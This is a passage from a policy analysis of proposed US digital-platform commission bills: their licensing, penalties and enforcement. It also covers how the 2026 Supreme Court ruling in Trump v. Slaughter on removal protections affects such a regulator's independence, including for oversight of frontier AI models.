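1. The commission designates a dominant platform by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. To help it find candidates, large operators must report their American visitor numbers each year.
2. A new Office of Licensing inside the commission "shall grant" the operator a licence. The only express ground for refusal is a finding by the federal committee on foreign investment that licensing a foreign applicant would threaten national security.
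3. Each year the operator's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information security officer jointly certify that it complies with the bill's rules on transparency, competition, privacy and national security. An officer who knowingly lies faces a fine of up to $10 million and five years in prison.
4. If the Office thinks an operator should lose its licence, it petitions the commission. The operator has up to 180 days to respond, and the commission then has up to 180 days to rule.
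5. If the commission grants the petition, the Office revokes the licence a year later, or a year after the commission determines that a court challenge will not succeed. The company then loses its corporate status under federal law and "may not operate in the United States".

The licence belongs to the company and comes automatically. The company could release any number of new AI models without asking for another licence, whereas a drug company needs approval for each medicine before selling it.

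Before revoking a licence, the commission must consider whether the operator engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused significant harm, and whether it failed to address the causes through steps such as dismissing the executive in charge. The bill does not expressly require the commission to find both. Even without a court case, revocation could take about two years from the petition.

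The annual certificate could cause trouble much sooner. The bill bans conflicts of interest such as Amazon running a marketplace while selling on it. Amazon's officers could not honestly certify compliance until the company changed its business, and the bill does not specify what happens to officers who decline to sign.

### Penalties and shared enforcement

The commission could impose a civil penalty of up to 15% of the annual revenue of a company's "ultimate parent entity", whereas S. 1671 left unclear whose revenue counts. For data breaches, the bill sets separate penalties of $150 for each breach of a person's data, capped at half of the parent's annual revenue, or three-quarters if the company failed to report the breach in time. A company that had followed the bill's security rules would owe nothing for the breach.

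The commission could also make a chief executive, chief financial officer or chief security officer pay damages and penalties for the company's violations, and the clause does not require it to show that the executive was at fault. Under a separate criminal provision, executives of dominant platforms who negligently failed to prevent certain violations of federal or state law would face up to a year in prison for a first offence. Those violations include some civil ones affecting 1% of a single state's population, which in Wyoming is fewer than 6,000 people.

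The FTC would enforce the competition and privacy titles alongside the commission, and the Justice Department would enforce the competition title. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could also sue under much of the bill. Having several enforcers would guard against inaction by the commission. But a company that satisfied the commission could still face FTC action over the same conduct, because the commission's conclusions would not limit any other federal agency's enforcement of other laws. The bill requires the commission to sign cooperation agreements with both agencies but does not specify which of them should act first.

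### The argument over licensing

In Warren's press release, Barry Lynn, head of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, praised the licence requirement as one of the measures that cut "straight to the heart of the threat" from dominant platforms. The basic argument for it is that a rich company can treat a fine as a business expense but cannot treat the loss of its right to operate that way.

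Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, had drawn new attention to AI licensing at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Altman wanted licences for AI models above a certain level of capability, but S. 2597 does not provide for such licences. Lenhart was undecided about licensing. She was glad that regulators approve medicines in advance, but thought online platforms had so many uses that judging their risks would take expertise from across the government.

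Critics of licensing often argue that it protects established companies, which can afford the paperwork, from new competitors. The economist Richard Langlois may have meant something similar when he wrote that the histories of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the FCC "should give us pause" (Langlois, 2023). Many economists think the ICC, which regulated railways and later trucking, ended up shielding the companies it oversaw from competition.

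This objection is weak against the bill's licence, since a start-up would not need one. It is stronger against title IV, which would impose the same broad duties on a company with ten employees as on Google. In *A Bipartisan Plan to Limit Big Tech*, published by the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer argued that a "licensing and policing" authority would stall American AI and help China. His argument is also more plausible against the duty of care than against an automatic licence.

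The danger of political pressure is more serious. CCIA (2023), a trade group for technology companies, warned of an agency open to "the political whims of the power players of the day". Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* called the proposed agency "speech police". That label is somewhat unfair, because the bill lets platforms write their own content rules and mainly regulates notices and appeals. But a platform would have to give a "reasonable factual basis" for removing a post, and the commission would decide whether it had done so. A platform that had not could be fined up to 15% of its revenue.

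The licence adds to that pressure. The President would appoint the director of the Office of Licensing without Senate confirmation, and only that office could begin a revocation. The director would have the same protection from removal as the commissioners. Without that protection, a President who disliked a platform's treatment of political allies could order the director to petition for revocation, and the company might give in long before the commission ruled.

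### The letter to Schumer

By January 2024 the sponsors of both bills were presenting them as an answer to AI. On 23 January, Bennet, Graham, Warren and Welch wrote to Chuck Schumer, who had been holding forums on AI for senators. They argued that the companies that already dominated the internet stood to gain from AI, and that it could worsen the harm those companies did to children and competition. They also warned that it would be a mistake "to fixate on AI" and ignore the wider industry, and that dividing oversight among existing agencies would leave gaps for companies to exploit.

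This is a good argument for regulating AI products together with the platforms that distribute them. It is a weaker argument for these two bills as protection against the dangers of the most advanced models, because neither 2023 text would have required those models to be tested before release.

The letter's historical examples make the gap more obvious. The senators cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FCC and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as specialist agencies that Congress created for risky new industries. Only the FCC is a commission. The FDA now approves new drugs before companies can sell them, and the FAA certifies aircraft designs, but both sit inside executive departments and their heads have no for-cause protection.

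## The Slaughter ruling and the independence it leaves

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he alleged none of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Trump had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

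Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which held that Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent on the same agency and clause, settled the matter. A divided appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. The Supreme Court suspended it, took the case before the appeals court had ruled, and decided against her on 29 June 2026.

### The majority's argument

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began with Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one President and requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do that alone, and Roberts reasoned that Presidents can answer for what their officers do only if they can dismiss those officers.

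The Constitution has no clause on removing officials apart from impeachment, so Roberts relied heavily on history. When the First Congress set up the Department of Foreign Affairs in 1789, the House struck words making its secretary "removable by the President". Supporters of the change feared that the words would seem to grant a power the President already had. The Court drew on that episode in Myers v. United States (1926). President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required, and the Court held that rule unconstitutional.

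Nine years later, in Humphrey's Executor, the Court ruled unanimously that Franklin Roosevelt had acted unlawfully when he fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. It reasoned that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power" and that its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Later decisions made that description hard to defend. In 1988 the Court acknowledged that the FTC's 1935 powers would now be considered executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it struck down for-cause protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

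Roberts concluded that Humphrey's Executor now covered only agencies with no executive power, and he overruled whatever else remained of it. He wrote that the FTC clearly fell outside that category because it makes rules with the force of law, decides cases in-house and sues private parties on behalf of the United States. His examples from digital regulation included the FTC's rules on when websites need a parent's consent to collect a child's data and a $2.5 billion judgment it won against Amazon.

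### The dissent and Gorsuch's warning

The best historical point in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent for three justices was that the House in 1789 debated whether the President needed the Senate's agreement to dismiss an officer, but did not vote on whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal. Myers was also about Senate consent. Roberts replied that if removal is part of the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict pardons. James Madison said in 1789 that Congress had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power, but one member's speech is weaker evidence than a vote.

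Sotomayor also argued that Congress had relied on the old rule. Since Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, more than a dozen Presidents had accepted such commissions, and Congress had given the commissions broad powers on the understanding that the White House would not fully control them. Roberts answered that Congress cannot acquire a President's power by using it for a long time. He also asked what would stop Congress from protecting the leaders of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor gave the sensible reply that Congress had not done so in 90 years and that courts could intervene if it went too far, but this doesn't set a clear limit.

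Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately about the consequences. Congress had given the commissions power to make law, enforce it and judge disputes, and the President now controls all three powers. Gorsuch wants courts to respond by limiting how much lawmaking Congress can hand over and by sending more cases to judges and juries.

If other justices follow him, both bills have a second constitutional problem. The Bennet–Welch bill is more vulnerable to the objection that it delegates lawmaking, since it leaves the commission to define "harmful content". Both bills are vulnerable on the right to a jury trial, because they would let a commission impose enormous fines itself. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own proceedings, partly because the claim resembled one that juries had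 long decided. A digital commission could argue that its rules create duties unknown to the old courts. That argument would be harder to make for the duty of care, which Tom Wheeler deliberately took from the common law.

### What happens to the Warren–Graham clause

Both commissions would make binding rules, decide cases in-house and take companies to court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress probably can no longer protect the members of such a body from dismissal. The Warren–Graham removal clause would therefore almost certainly be invalid. Removing one of the three powers would not save it, because Roberts wrote that any agency carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties exercises executive power.

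The rest of the bill would probably survive if a court struck down the commissioners' removal protection. Section 2805 is a severability clause, meant to keep the rest of a law in force when courts strike down one part. The Supreme Court noted in Slaughter that it has usually cut out an invalid removal clause and left the other provisions in place. Senators who voted for an independent commission with licences and 15% fines would then have created a commission that answers to the President. They could avoid this by adding a clause under which the commission's strongest powers lapse if its members lose their removal protection.

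The bill's director of licensing is a harder case because the Court in Slaughter did not decide whether Congress can still restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under someone other than the President. Before the ruling, the Court accepted such restrictions for officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. The director, who would decide whether to petition to revoke Google's licence to operate, hardly fits that description. Even if the director were protected from removal, the commissioners ruling on the petition would not be.

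### Why silence no longer protects the Bennet–Welch commissioners

The Bennet–Welch bill has no removal clause for a court to strike down. Before June 2026, its supporters could have cited Wiener v. United States (1958) to argue that it didn't need one. That case concerned the War Claims Commission, which compensated Americans held by the enemy during the Second World War. The commission's statute had no removal clause either, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the President could not dismiss a member at will, because Congress had set up the commission to decide claims on their merits, much as a court would.

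Lawyers came to assume that agencies with much wider powers had similar protection. The statutes for the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) contain no removal clause either. Gorsuch observed that the omission had generally not prevented such agencies from being independent in practice "until today".

The practice relied on a guess about what Congress wanted, which doesn't matter if the Constitution forbids it. Some of Wiener may survive for bodies that only judge cases, since Roberts left open the status of Tax Court judges, but the Bennet–Welch commission would do far more than that.

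The assumption was already failing before the ruling. Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* recounts how Trump became the first President to fire an FEC commissioner affiliated with the opposition party when he removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat. She had served for 23 years, 18 of them after her term expired. She called the firing illegal but did not contest it in court.

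### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day as Slaughter, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud. Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the law entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to respond, and that a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement.

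Roberts also upheld the for-cause protection of Federal Reserve governors. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private shareholders chose most or all of each bank's directors. Roberts read this history as an early decision to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and he placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks had not regulated anyone. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with Slaughter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

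A digital regulator could try to use the same reasoning by arguing that political control over what people read is at least as dangerous as political control over money. But the Court relied on a specific history, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the two rulings suggest the Court might look for founding-era models when it judges protections for other officials. The nearest early equivalent of a communications agency is the Post Office, and Myers upheld the president's power to remove a postmaster. The Interstate Commerce Commission is a much closer model for a digital regulator, but it was created almost a century after the founding.

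Congress could not solve the problem by putting the new regulator inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the ruling does not suggest Congress could give the central bank powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and regulating chatbots would surely be such a power.

Roberts left one other small opening by accepting that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own work, such as gathering information. Congress could probably protect the members of a body that tested AI models and published the results from at-will removal. If the same body could also fine a developer or block a release, that protection would face the same constitutional problem as the FTC's.

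### How one party could run the commission

Suppose the commission has five members, three from the President's party and two from the other, and the President dismisses the two without nominating replacements. The remaining three meet the quorum in both 2023 bills, so the commission can still make rules and impose fines. It also complies with the party cap, which forbids a fourth member from the same party but does not require any from another. Trump has done much the same at the FTC, where he left the Democratic seats vacant, as Michigan Public reported.

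A new President may take office with three opponents and two allies on the commission. Dismissing the three opponents would leave it one member short of a quorum. Under the Warren–Graham bill, the President could send the Senate a nominee, wait a little over 90 days and then appoint an acting commissioner without Senate consent. One party would then control a working commission within about four months of the inauguration.

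The President could also fill the empty seats with sympathetic people who belong to neither major party. The laws that set party caps don't mention Republicans or Democrats, as a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog points out. The Senate would have to confirm permanent appointees, but a Senate led by the President's party might not object.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a party cap is valid since Slaughter. The Washington Times (2025) cited a 2018 count of 23 agencies with party-balance rules, 11 of which also had removal protection. It also quoted William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, who said that Trump had not challenged those rules in court. A challenger could now argue that a cap interferes with the President's choice of subordinates. Defenders would answer that Congress creates these offices and has always set qualifications for them. A President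 has little reason to bring the case if he can dismiss the other party's members.

### Substitutes for removal protection

The Congressional Research Service lists several things Congress could still do, including a quorum rule, a requirement for more than a bare majority of votes, and wider use of Senate confirmation. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies act. Both bills already have a quorum, but it is too low to stop the manoeuvre described above. The effect of a stricter rule depends on the numbers:

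| Rule for a five-member commission | After the President dismisses both minority members | What could stop the commission without any dismissals |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three, as in the 2023 bills | The other three can act | Three empty seats |
| Quorum of four | The other three cannot act | Two empty seats, or two members staying away |
| Four votes for any decision | The other three cannot act | Two empty seats, or two members refusing to agree |
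| Votes of two-thirds of serving members, with a quorum of three | The other three can act, and two votes are enough | Two of five members voting no |

As the last row shows, a supermajority requirement protects the minority only if drafters set it as a fixed number of votes. If they set it as a share of the members in office, each dismissal lowers the number of votes needed.

A quorum of four or a four-vote rule would give the President a reason to keep at least one member of the other party, but it would also give that party a veto whenever its two members acted together. Such rules can leave a commission unable to act. The FEC, which needs four votes from six members for most important decisions, has often deadlocked along party lines, and it lost its quorum in spring 2025 after Weintraub's dismissal and two Republican departures.

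These rules would also let a President who disliked regulation stop the commission from acting by dismissing two members. In July 2026 Trump dismissed all the remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission, a bipartisan body that helps states run elections, according to NPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission*. A commission with no members cannot act under any quorum rule. The White House cited Slaughter as its authority, and PBS's *Trump ousts election commission members in latest push to reshape U.S. voting* called the firings the first test of the new power.

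The 2026 Bennet–Welch proposal would have the commission review frontier AI models before release, so the effect of a deadlock would depend on the default rule. A deadlock would let every model through if developers could go ahead unless the commission objected, but would hold back every model, including safe ones, if they needed its approval. A sensible compromise would be to require four votes for fines and permanent rules but only a simple majority for a short pause. A one-party commission could still use the pause against a company the President disliked.

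Senate confirmation gives the commission only limited independence from the President. Both bills already require it for commissioners, and Congress could extend it to the Warren–Graham director of licensing. The Senate can reject a bad nominee, or refuse to confirm anyone and so deny the commission a quorum, but it cannot stop the President from firing a good commissioner. Confirmation is also a weak check when the President's party controls the Senate.

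### White House review of rules

Presidents can influence a commission without dismissing anyone. For decades the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, has reviewed the most important draft rules from executive departments. In February 2025 Trump extended that review to many independent agencies through Executive Order 14215. The Bennet–Welch bill exempts the commission from budget-office clearance only for the questions it sends to companies, so the exemption would not prevent review of its draft rules.

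Congress could exempt the rules as well. But commissioners who ignored the President's objections would now risk their jobs, so the exemption might make little difference. Gorsuch also pointed to a 2026 rule that removes ordinary civil service protections from tens of thousands of government posts. The engineers and researchers the commission would recruit under either bill could have less job security than earlier regulators' staff had.

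### Should a President control a digital regulator?

Supporters of the ruling think this is how democratic government should work. Roberts wrote that when an agency does badly, people should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". He added that officials shielded from the President still face political pressure, since they tend to become more obedient to Congress. The argument for accountability is strong for frontier AI. A decision to hold back a powerful model could affect national security and the whole economy, and it is reasonable to want an elected person to take responsibility for it.

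Critics fear that the decision puts too much power in one office. Issue One, a political reform group, said it concentrates "even more power in the president's hands" and called on Congress to step in. Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, described how the danger could grow as agencies come under common control. A business out of favour might survive an FCC investigation, he suggested, but might not survive an FTC rule against its trade practices and a case before a third agency as well. He also recalled that in September 2025 the FCC's chairman objected to a late-night host's remarks, said "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," and warned of more work ahead for the agency if broadcasters did not act.

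A digital commission would add several more ways to apply that pressure. It would judge whether a platform had good reason to remove a post under the Warren–Graham bill, and could demand assessments of harmful content under the Bennet–Welch bill. The critics have the better argument about powers like these, because elections are a poor check on a private threat. If a platform quietly changes its rules after a call from a commissioner, there may be no order for a court to review or decision for voters to judge. A published safety test that applies to every frontier model would be much harder to misuse in this way.

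Congress has more control over this choice before it passes a law than after. As Gorsuch noted, Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep that power can veto any bill to take it back. Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto.
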